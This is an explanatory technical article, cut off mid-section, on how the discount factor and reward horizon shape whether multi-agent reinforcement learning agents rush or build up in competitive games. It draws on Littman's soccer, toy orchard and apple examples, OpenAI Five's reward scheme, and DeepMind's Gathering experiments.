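# Reward horizon and learned strategy in multi-agent reinforcement learning games

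## Games, rewards and the meaning of a reward horizon

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that chooses actions. After each action it receives a number, called its reward, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward over time. Applications include board games, video games, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading.

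"Reward horizon" loosely means how far ahead rewards still count. Rewards arrive at different times, and whoever sets up the training has to decide how much a late reward counts relative to an early one. The reward horizon, the timing of the rewards and the length of the game together influence which strategy the agents learn. Among rivals, an important difference between strategies is whether they attack early. A rush relies on an early attack to win, while a build-up strategy invests first and attacks later. In some games, all players do best if nobody attacks.

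### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953, and *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) applied it to learning agents. At each step, the game is in a state that includes everything relevant to its future, such as where the pieces stand, who holds the ball or how much time is left. All players choose an action at the same time. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and each player's reward. A player's policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each state. An episode is one play of the game from the starting state to the end.

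Littman's test case was two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. A player could step in one of four directions or stand still. A player who walked into the other while carrying the ball lost it to them, and carrying the ball into the goal scored a point. Even in this small game, a good attacker has to act partly at random, because a clever defender can block any fixed move indefinitely.

The type of conflict in a game depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game all players receive the same reward. General-sum games have no such restriction, and many are mixed-motive, meaning that the players can gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht,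 Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −3 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −5. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both end up with −3.

The effect of an attack depends on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, harming the rival is the same as helping oneself, so a player only has to decide when to attack and how much growth or defence to give up for it. In a mixed-motive game, an attack can also destroy gains that both sides would have shared. When all players share the same reward, there is nobody to attack unless they are competing as a team against another team.

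Designers also choose how often reward arrives. Littman's soccer has sparse reward, which comes only with the final result. Dense reward comes for many events along the way. In Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a player immediately receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Sparse reward can have a clearer meaning. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an agent 1 at the end of an episode if its play met a stated goal, such as reaching a target without a collision, and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. But a beginner may almost never reach the goal, which leaves it little to learn from, so designers often add rewards for intermediate events. This practice,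 called reward shaping, can change the strategy the agents learn unless it takes a special form.

### Learning against other learners

An agent's opponents are usually learning too. In the simplest arrangement, independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. This reduces the number of actions each learner has to explore. In a foraging task with two agents and six actions each, a central learner had to explore 36 joint actions in every state, while each independent learner explored six. Albrecht and colleagues found that both methods reached the best joint policy, but the independent learners reached it sooner.

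An independent learner's environment keeps changing during training because the other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that such a learner faces a single-agent problem exactly when the other agents' policies are fixed. When they are not, learning may cycle or never settle. Leibo and colleagues accept this as part of what they study, since they ask what behaviour a given learning rule produces rather than which policy is best.

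Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. This gives the agent an opponent of roughly equal strength, and if the players' roles are alike, one policy can learn from every player's experience. Albrecht and colleagues note that many papers use the term more loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same algorithm but each has its own policy. Two of Littman's four soccer players learned by self-play in this looser sense.

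Success against training partners can be misleading. Littman froze his trained players and then trained a new challenger against each one. The two players that had learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return each action will bring, had beaten a randomly moving opponent in more than 99% of decided games, but they won no games against their challengers. They were exploitable, meaning that an opponent could learn their weakness and beat them.

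### The discount factor

What a learning algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of an agent's rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. For player *i* the discounted return is

$$G_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count alike.

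Discounting is used partly to keep returns finite. In a game that never ends, the undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite, and two policies with infinite totals are hard to compare. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than *r*, the return cannot exceed *r*/(1−γ). Littman adds that some games have no optimal strategy without discounting, because a player always does better by putting off a risky move a little longer. Discounting, he writes, has the effect of "goading the players into trying to win sooner rather than later".

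The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of all the weights. An endless stream of one point per step is therefore worth 1/(1−γ) points received immediately. The half-life is the delay *k* at which a reward has lost half its weight. Solving γ^k = 1/2 gives *k* = ln 2/(−ln γ).

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
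|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Raising the discount factor slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, lengthens the effective horizon tenfold. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. A reward at the horizon has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate reward, and all the rewards beyond it together carry the same fraction of the total weight.

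Papers define "effective horizon" differently. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses the term only for the half-life and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon"; at γ = 0.95, these are 13.5 and 20 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the span that holds all but a fraction ε of the weight, which for a constant discount factor is log ε/log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon could therefore be 69, 100 or 299 steps, depending on the definition.

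### Discounting as a chance of ending

The discount factor also has a reading that involves no impatience. Suppose that every reward counts in full, but that after each step the game ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the players do. The first reward always arrives. The next arrives only if the game survives one draw, which has probability γ, and the reward at step *t* only if it survives *t* draws, which has probability γ^t. The expected total is therefore

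$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(\text{game reaches step } t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]$$

where E[r_t] is the expected reward at step *t* if the game gets that far. This is exactly the expected discounted return. Take γ = 0.9 and one point per step. The discounted return is 10, and a game with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step lasts ten steps on average and pays ten points. So the effective horizon is the mean length of the random game, and the half-life, up to rounding, is its median length.

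The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the game continues after each step. On this reading, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes discounted problems as finite, although people often mistake them for infinite ones. Littman trained his soccer players with γ = 0.9 and, when he tested them against a random opponent, gave every step a corresponding 0.1 probability of ending the game in a draw.

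The two versions agree only in expectation. The random game varies a great deal in length from play to play, so an agent trained to avoid risk would not treat them as equivalent. The random game also has the same chance of ending in every state and after every action, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that γ may misrepresent endings that depend on the state or the action. An attack that can eliminate a player causes such an ending, which has to be included in the rules of the game because no choice of γ can represent it.

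Albrecht and colleagues hold that the discount factor γ is part of the problem's definition, not an algorithm setting to tune. Leibo and colleagues instead list it among the agent's properties and vary it. On either view, changing γ may also change which policy is best.

### Four quantities that share a name

"Horizon" can refer to the discount factor, the length of the episode, the delay between an action and its reward, or the span over which the learning algorithm connects the two. The literature does little to distinguish these meanings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts tasks "by their horizon" into those with a fixed number of steps, those that stop at a terminal state, those that continue forever with discounted rewards, and those judged by long-run average reward. Adalat and colleagues use the term for a cap on the number of steps.

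A small invented game separates them. Two players tend neighbouring orchards. At each step, a player either gathers, which yields 1 apple immediately, or raids, which takes 2 apples from the rival *d* steps later if the game is still running. The episode ends after *T* steps. The state includes the clock and any stolen apples yet to arrive, as a Markov game requires. Neither action interferes with later ones, so each step can be considered separately. Gathering is worth 1, and a raid is worth 2γ^d if the apples arrive before the episode ends.

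In the baseline case, γ = 0.99, *T* = 200 and *d* = 10, and the learning algorithm credits each action with all discounted rewards up to the end of the episode. The table shows how changing one quantity at a time affects a raid in the opening step.

| Change | Value of a raid | Value of gathering | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 1 | Raid |
| Discount factor falls to 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 | Gather |
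| Episode shrinks to 10 steps | 0 | 1 | Gather |
| Delay grows to 100 steps | 0.73 | 1 | Gather |
| Algorithm credits only the next 5 steps | 1.81, credited as 0 | 1 | Gather |

Because the loot is twice the harvest, raiding is the better choice whenever the loot arrives within one half-life. A delay of ten steps is well within a half-life of 69 steps but longer than one of 6.6, and a delay of a hundred steps is longer than both. In the ten-step episode, the loot never arrives. The last row differs from the others because raiding is still the better action by the agent's own objective, but the algorithm never connects the loot with the raid that brought it. Many algorithms can learn from more distant rewards by bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own estimate of future value in place of rewards not yet observed. Here, that helps only once the estimate includes the value of loot that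 has yet to arrive.

Someone who watched only the play would see four peaceful agents and could not tell their reasons apart. A longer reward horizon leads to more raiding in the orchards because a raid gives up reward now for more later. In games where an attack wins immediately, a shorter horizon can favour attacking. The discount factor also determines what kind of game the agents are playing. At γ = 0.99, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma for nearly the whole episode. Raiding is better for each player whatever the rival does, but if both raid throughout, their gains and losses cancel and neither gathers anything. At γ = 0.9, there is no dilemma because gathering is better for each player and for both together.

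The effect of discounting depends on episode length and on when rewards arrive. Leibo and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a default discount factor of 0.99, so the effective horizon covered a tenth of the episode, and a reward in the final step had almost no weight at the start. If reward comes only at the end and every episode lasts exactly *T* steps, discounting multiplies all outcomes by the same γ^T and doesn't change the ranking of policies. If a win can end the episode early, discounting gives an early win more weight than a late one. Adalat and colleagues therefore analyse fixed and early-ending episodes separately.

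### Measuring early aggression

Early aggression is attacking opponents early in an episode at the expense of growth, defence or cooperation. The most direct measure is the rate of attacking actions. In Gathering, each of two players can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so the only incentive to fire is to collect the apples alone while the rival is out. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of beam actions by the time during which both players were present. Dividing by the whole episode would understate the aggression of the most effective attackers, because it would include the time when they had no rival to fire at. Since the measure is continuous, the experimenters had to set two thresholds to classify policies as cooperative or defecting, and policies between the two count as neither.

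The attack rate for a whole episode shows how often an agent attacks but not when, so it helps to record the step of the first attack too. Agents usually take some random actions during training to explore, which can distort this measure. At the lowest exploration setting in Gathering, one action in ten was drawn at random from eight possibilities, so an agent that had learned never to fire would still fire in 1.25% of steps, with its first shot at around step 80 on average. It is safer to switch exploration off before measuring. When averaging the first-attack step across episodes, leaving out those without an attack makes a mostly peaceful agent seem quick to attack.

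In strategy games where players use resources to build, the share they spend on attack measures the growth they gave up, which is the other half of the definition. This measure is ambiguous by itself, since an army may be only for defense.

Game length is the easiest measure to record but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because a short game can mean either that the agent attacked early or that it left itself open. One of Littman's policies, trained against a randomly moving opponent, was tested against a simple hand-written player. Its games were short, so it completed 14,300 of them, far more than any of the other three policies, but it won only 26.1%. Game length is therefore best reported separately for wins and losses.

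Win rates show none of this. Against the random opponent, Littman's four policies had nearly identical win rates, between 99.3% and 99.5%, but they differed greatly in tempo. In the same 100,000 steps, the slowest completed 6,500 games and the fastest 11,300. With a one-in-ten chance of a draw at each step, roughly 10,000 more games per policy must have ended in random draws, so "completed" can only mean that someone scored. On that reading, about 53% of the fastest policy's games and 39% of the slowest policy's ended in a goal.

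The win rate is even less informative in self-play. An agent playing an exact copy of itself in a symmetric zero-sum game wins as often as it loses, whatever its strategy. It could shift from rushing to patient build-up during training, and its win rate would stay the same.

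## When discounting makes a quick win worth more than a likelier slow one

Littman's remark that discounting pushes players to win sooner has a simple exact form. Suppose that a win brings +1, a loss brings −1, and nothing else brings any reward. A strategy that wins with probability *p*, and otherwise loses, earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If its games end at step *T*, discounting multiplies that amount by γ^T, so at the start of the game the strategy is worth

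$$V = (2p-1)\,\gamma^{T}$$

If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, a rush that wins 55% of its games is worth 0.10 without discounting, and a build-up that wins 65% is worth 0.30, three times as much. But if the rush ends at step 200 and the build-up at step 1,000, discounting multiplies the build-up's value by an extra factor of γ^800. The two strategies are equally good when γ^800 = 1/3, which gives γ ≈ 0.9986, an effective horizon of about 730 steps. At any shorter horizon, the rush is better.

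| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of the rush | Value of the build-up | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.00001 | Rush |
| 0.998 | 500 | 0.067 | 0.041 | Rush |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.110 | Build-up |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 0.094 | 0.222 | Build-up |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.100 | 0.300 | Build-up |

At γ = 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the rush is worth about a thousand times as much as the build-up. For any two strategies that win more often than they lose, where the slower one also wins more often, the preference flips at an effective horizon of roughly

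$$\frac{T_{\text{slow}}-T_{\text{quick}}}{\ln\dfrac{2p_{\text{slow}}-1}{2p_{\text{quick}}-1}}$$

Even a build-up that won every game at step 1,000 would be worth less than the rush, which wins 55% of its games, at horizons below about 350 steps. If the build-up won only 56% of its games, it would need a horizon of about 4,400 steps to match the rush.

The threshold also depends on the reward for losing. If a loss brings 0 instead of −1, the same strategy is still better at γ = 1. With discounting, however, the comparison is between 0.55γ^200 and 0.65γ^1000, and the build-up needs an effective horizon of about 4,800 steps, instead of 730, to be the better strategy. The threshold is higher because the win rates differ by a factor of only 1.18, whereas the margins of wins over losses differ by a factor of three.

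Adalat and colleagues, who use this kind of reward, give a condition that limits how much discounting favors faster successes. If no game lasts longer than *H* steps, a discount factor of at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted return within ξ of the probability of success, because even a success in the last step keeps a weight of at least 1−ξ. For games of up to 1,000 steps and a gap of at most 0.05, the effective horizon has to be about 19,500 steps, nearly twenty times the maximum game length.

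### Why the losing side should delay

For a player who expects to lose, 2*p* − 1 is negative, and a smaller γ^T makes the expected loss smaller. The weaker opponent in the same example can fight immediately and win 45% of games at step 200, or hold out behind its defences and win 35% at step 1,000. At γ = 0.998, fighting is worth −0.067 and holding out is worth −0.041, so the player does better by holding out, even though this lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The preference flips at the same horizon of about 730 steps.

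Discounting therefore gives the stronger side a reason to hurry and the weaker side a reason to stall. A symmetric game between two copies of one agent starts with *p* = 1/2, where the formula gives zero for a game of any length, so speed starts to matter only once one side is ahead.

That changes if wins and losses come at different times. When wins come at step *T*_w and losses at step *T*_l, the value becomes

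$$V = p\,\gamma^{T_w} - (1-p)\,\gamma^{T_l}$$

At γ = 0.998, an attack that either wins at step 200 or loses at step 1,000 is worth more than an even game if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. If it instead loses at step 200 or wins at step 1,000, it has to succeed more than 83% of the time. Whether discounting favours a rush therefore depends partly on how long the attacker can survive after it fails.

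### Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry

At γ = 1, the factor γ^T is always 1, so the length of a game doesn't affect its value. The build-up beats the rush, but a strategy that won the same 65% of games after 10,000 steps would score the same as the build-up. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) studies this indifference to speed in a small board game. It starts from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play from the final result alone. Agents trained this way often make weak moves when victory is assured, and occasionally they fail to win as a result.

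In the board game, two chess kings start at opposite ends of a 3-by-9 board. A player wins by capturing the other king or by reaching the opposite end. In one position, one move wins in 11 turns and another wins in 15. With a plain reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the two moves are equally good.

Schmidt and colleagues compared this plain reward with one that falls linearly from +1 for an immediate win to 0 at a limit of 180 turns, where the game counts as a draw. They also tried a reward based on rank, with quick wins ranked highest and quick losses lowest. An outcome better than a fraction *f* of recent games on the same side earned 2*f* − 1. After every 25 training games, each agent played 18 games against a perfect player.

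Agents with the plain reward took time to unlearn moves that ran out the clock. Even at the end of training, they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions, which makes sense because their reward penalised late and early losses equally. The straight-line reward led to optimal play quickly, but the test favoured it by scoring games with the same formula. The rank-based agent started slowly because it first needed a record of past games, but then it also improved quickly.

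Ranking removes the need to choose a penalty for slowness, but the agent may still gain by accepting a lower chance of winning to finish sooner. If half of a side's recent games were wins, the slowest win earns about 0 and the fastest about 1. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that adds a bonus for every win, however slow. At the setting they used, the same wins would earn about 0.25 to 0.75, so speed matters less relative to the result.

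A mild preference for speed can help when there is no rival to exploit it. In *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022), stronger discounting clearly raised the final score in *Freeway*, an Atari game in which the player repeatedly crosses a road within a time limit. The paper suggests that an agent with weak discounting kept repeating the first route it found, however slow. But long games alone don't prove that an agent is indifferent to speed. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained only on wins and losses, averages about 730 turns per game against itself and still plays at a superhuman level.

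### OpenAI Five and its horizon

In 2018 and 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five players each defend a base. Every player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, largely from killing the computer-controlled "creeps" that march towards each base. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. It can spend the opening collecting resources or group up early to attack.

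A typical game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one neural network controlled its five heroes. The system learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against past ones. It lost both its games at the 2018 world championship, but in April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0. By then, according to OpenAI, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

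In a report on an earlier stage of the project, OpenAI (2018) describes raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced its learning algorithm was half a second. Berner and colleagues state the horizon in game time:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *T* is the duration of one step, 0.133 seconds, not the length of the game. The half-life is about 69% of *H*. In the run that beat OG, *H* rose from 60 to 840 seconds.

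| Horizon *H* | γ | Half-life | Weight of a win 20 minutes away | Weight of a win 45 minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 seconds | 0.998 | 46 seconds | practically 0 | practically 0 | Start of the run described in 2018 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 0.1% | practically 0 | Starting agent of the horizon experiment |
| 7.4 minutes | 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7% | 0.2% | End of the run described in 2018 |
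| 14 minutes | 0.9998 | 9.7 minutes | 24% | 4% | End of the run that beat OG |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 42 minutes | 72% | 47% | Experiment with win/loss reward only |

At a half-life of five minutes, a win 45 minutes away is nine half-lives away, so it counts for 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%, of an immediate win. Bootstrapping does not change this, because the agent's estimate of future value includes the same discounting. The system therefore had to learn the opening almost entirely from rewards in the first part of the game.

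### Rewards for farming and for attacking

OpenAI's designers supplied many such rewards. The table lists those in Berner and colleagues' paper. "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, and "hero" rewards go to the hero who earned them.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient, for all of its health | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
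| Destroying a tower, first to fourth tier | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine, a healing building | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks, which strengthens one's own creeps | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 | Team |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Spending gold on items, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
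| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gaining health, for a full bar | 2 | Hero |
| Gaining mana, the energy for spells, for a full bar | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing one's own side's creep, to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

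The designers gave kills negative rewards because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the large total. Two-thirds of the reward for a building arrived gradually as it lost health, and the rest when it was destroyed. The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not find ways to gain together. They modelled the scheme loosely on potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but that guarantee did not apply here.

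At γ = 0.9997, the 5 points for a win 45 minutes away were worth only about 0.01 points at the start of the game, or less than two units of gold. At the final horizon of 14 minutes, they were worth about 33 units. Destroying a first-tier tower was worth 375 units to every hero, and the team received that reward soon after the attack. So the agents had an incentive to attack towers early even if they learned nothing about how the game would end.

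Another rule changed how much rewards counted at different times. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,t/10\text{ min}}$$

where *t* is the time since the game began. The multiplier is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.22 after thirty and 0.10 after 45. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, and one who struggles to kill a single creep early on may later kill many at once. Without the correction, Berner and colleagues explain, the late game would produce most of the reward and training would neglect the opening.

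Because the multiplier falls at a constant rate, it works like extra discounting of the rewards it applies to. Combined with the nominal horizon of 14 minutes, it gives them an effective horizon of about eight minutes. For gold, this partly offsets the higher income of the late game. But the reward for a tower doesn't grow with the heroes' power, so the same tower is worth nearly three times as much at minute 10 as at minute 30, which favors early attack beyond what γ already does. The reward for winning keeps its full size, so its importance relative to the other rewards grows tenfold by minute 45. Berner and colleagues do not report a run that removed only this multiplier, so its effect on the timing of attacks is unknown.

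The designers also had to decide how far each hero should benefit from its teammates' success. A setting called team spirit, written τ, mixed each hero's own reward ρ_i with the team's average:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

If one of five heroes earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. When τ, the weight on that average, is 0.3, the hero keeps 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. At τ = 1, all five get 0.2. A hero who gives up gold to join an attack may therefore lose reward at τ = 0 but gain it at τ = 1. During training of the system that beat OG, τ rose from 0.3 to 1.

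A low τ makes it easier for a beginner to learn which of its own actions worked, because fewer of its rewards come from what its teammates did. Berner and colleagues found that agents learned fastest with τ = 0 at the very beginning and with τ = 0.5 at somewhat higher skill. They expected τ = 1 to be best later, since winning is a team result, but their runs were too short to reach that stage.

### What happened when the horizon grew

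Berner and colleagues also tested the horizon itself by taking a trained agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training at several horizons, with one run kept at 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a trained agent because they expected long-term planning only in skilled play. They then measured how often each resulting agent beat the starting agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

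Berner and colleagues concluded that their algorithm could learn from consequences many minutes away. The comparison supports this reasonably well, since the runs shared a starting point and the control run shows how much ordinary further training helped. The comparison doesn't show what the agents with longer horizons did differently. They could have won more often by attacking later, by attacking earlier with better preparation, or without changing their timing.

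Strong play did not require the longest horizon. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and software. Its horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues infer that OpenAI Five's increase from 360 to 840 seconds was unimportant. Rerun differed in other ways, including a simpler training history, so it may have won despite the shorter horizon.

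Another run removed all the intermediate rewards and lengthened the horizon to one hour, so that a win 45 minutes away kept almost half its weight. The agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but much more slowly than with the full set of rewards. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought that it played the opening less effectively and had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This suggests that giving a distant win enough weight does not by itself teach an agent how to open. But the horizon and the rewards changed together, so we cannot separate their effects from this run.

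OpenAI had already tried win/loss reward in the simpler one-on-one version of the game. Training took about ten times as long and partly stalled, and the final agent played at the level of semi-professional players.

### Did the horizon cause the fast style?

OpenAI's 2018 report describes an agent that moved from the early game to the middle game faster than its opponents. It ambushed heroes who had moved too far forward and grouped up to take towers before the other side could organise a defence. It also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who normally get resources last. This made the team's damage peak sooner and helped it "ensure a fast win".

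OpenAI's agents may have grouped up to attack towers because discounting made a quick win worth more. OpenAI interpreted the behaviour in the opposite way, as support for its belief that the system was optimising over a long horizon. Grouping up takes time that heroes could spend collecting gold, so on this view the agents were giving up immediate reward for control of the map, which brings reward later. Another possible explanation is that destroying a tower brought a large reward directly. What OpenAI observed is consistent with all three explanations.

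Berner and colleagues describe how the system's style of play changed over a longer period. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to saving up resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if the enemy avoided the early fights, the system fell behind, could not recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later in training, it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind, but still put heavy pressure on opponents when it had a significant lead.

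Discounting most favours a strategy that wins quickly and loses slowly. At a half-life of five minutes, a win after 20 minutes has a weight of 1/16 and a loss after 45 minutes has a weight of 1/512. If only the final result counted, a strategy with these timings would break even with one win in 33 games. The later habit of pressing when ahead and avoiding fights when behind also fits this pattern. But it is ordinary good play in Dota 2 too, so it would probably appear without discounting.

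The agents preferred fighting early in training, when the horizon was shorter. But they were also less skilled then, team spirit was lower and their opponents were weaker. Berner and colleagues say this style of play is hard to analyse rigorously and think the intermediate rewards probably influenced it, but they do not link it to the horizon.

One episode from the project comes closer to such a link. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap with "higher short-term reward but lower long-term one", because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. A longer horizon might have made the trap less attractive, but the designers instead assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison showed little benefit from these assignments. Nobody reported how the tendency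 to group varied with γ.

The match records are also inconclusive. Berner and colleagues list 24 games against strong human teams between June 2018 and April 2019. The 19 wins lasted 27 minutes on average and the five losses 44 minutes. However, nine of the wins ended when the humans surrendered, which OpenAI Five never did. The ten wins played to the end averaged 32 minutes, still shorter than the losses, but the opponents and the version of the agent changed between matches, and a stronger team would probably win sooner anyway.

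### Later experiments with γ

A direct test of the speed premium would have to train agents that differ only in γ, in a game that ends when one side wins, and record when they first attack. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary only γ in a competitive game, and none of the earlier ones it found measured when agents attacked.

The closest evidence on this trade-off between quick wins and likelier ones comes from *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which trained teams of eleven simulated footballers against the game's built-in opponent with discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The agents with γ = 1, which means no discounting, learned faster and more steadily. A match lasts 3,000 steps, but the effective horizon is only about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995.

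The result is consistent with the advantage of longer horizons in Dota 2, but it provides little evidence about rushing. Song and colleagues judged the agents by how often they won, and a football match continues after a goal, so a team cannot end it early by attacking. The built-in opponent also didn't learn, so it could not adapt to punish hasty attacks.

Experiments can record an agent's behaviour as well as its success. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) varied the discount factor γ in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and counted how often the agent visited a room where it could observe its partner but earned no immediate reward. At γ = 0.999 the agent kept making these visits, although training became unstable.

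## How a longer horizon can raise aggression

A longer horizon can give agents more reason to attack when play continues afterwards, as it does in many games. The attacker gives up time it could have used to collect rewards, and it benefits only later, while the rival is weaker or absent. Agents with a longer horizon give that later benefit more weight. When a successful attack ends the game, by contrast, discounting favours a quick win, and a longer horizon weakens that reason to hurry.

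### When an attack pays for itself

Suppose that two players collect apples from the same trees, 0.1 apple each per step. One of them stops collecting for ten steps to aim at the other. A hit puts the rival out of the game for 25 steps, and during that time the attacker collects an extra 0.1 apple per step, because nobody else is taking the rival's share. Without discounting, the attacker gives up 1 apple and gains 2.5. With discounting, the attack is worth

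$$V = -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{a}}{1-\gamma} + g\,\gamma^{a}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}$$

where *a* is the number of steps spent aiming, *c* the harvest lost in each of them, *N* the length of the rival's absence and *g* the extra harvest per step while it lasts.

| γ | Cost of aiming | Gain from the absence | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.06 |
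| 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.01 | +1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | +1.50 |

The attack's discounted gain equals its discounted loss at γ ≈ 0.945, an effective horizon of about 18 steps. As γ rises from 0.9 to 1, the loss grows by about half, while the gain, which comes later, grows almost eightfold.

The break-even point moves with the details of the game:

| Change to the example | Break-even γ | Effective horizon (steps) |
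|---|---|---|
| None | 0.945 | 18 |
| Rival never returns | 0.933 | 15 |
| Rival stays out for 15 steps | 0.968 | 31 |
| Rival stays out for 10 steps or fewer | Never pays | – |
| Attack succeeds only half the time | 0.987 | 78 |
| Extra harvest of 0.04 apple per step or less | Never pays | – |

An agent with γ = 0.9 would lose by attacking even if the rival never came back, because rewards ten steps away count for only 35% of their full value. The break-even point depends on how much the rival's absence adds relative to what the agent gives up by aiming, so a larger supply of apples that doubled both *c* and *g* would leave it unchanged. The example leaves out retaliation, which can make the same attack a net loss.

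None of this gives the attacker a reason to strike early in the episode, because the hit is worth the same at step 100 as at step 800. It stops being worthwhile only near the end, when too few steps remain to benefit from the rival's absence. A long horizon encourages early attacks mainly where the gains persist. Suppose that the ten-step attack instead captures a patch of ground that yields only 0.01 extra apple per step, but for the rest of a 1,000-step episode. Without discounting, this attack is worth 8.9 apples at the start, 3.9 at the midpoint and −0.1 at step 900. At γ = 0.99 it is worth −0.05 even at the start, while at γ = 0.999 it is worth 5.2 at the start.

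### Gathering and Wolfpack

The best-known experiments on this question are by Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Each agent learned independently, using a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network), and saw only the part of the map around and ahead of it.

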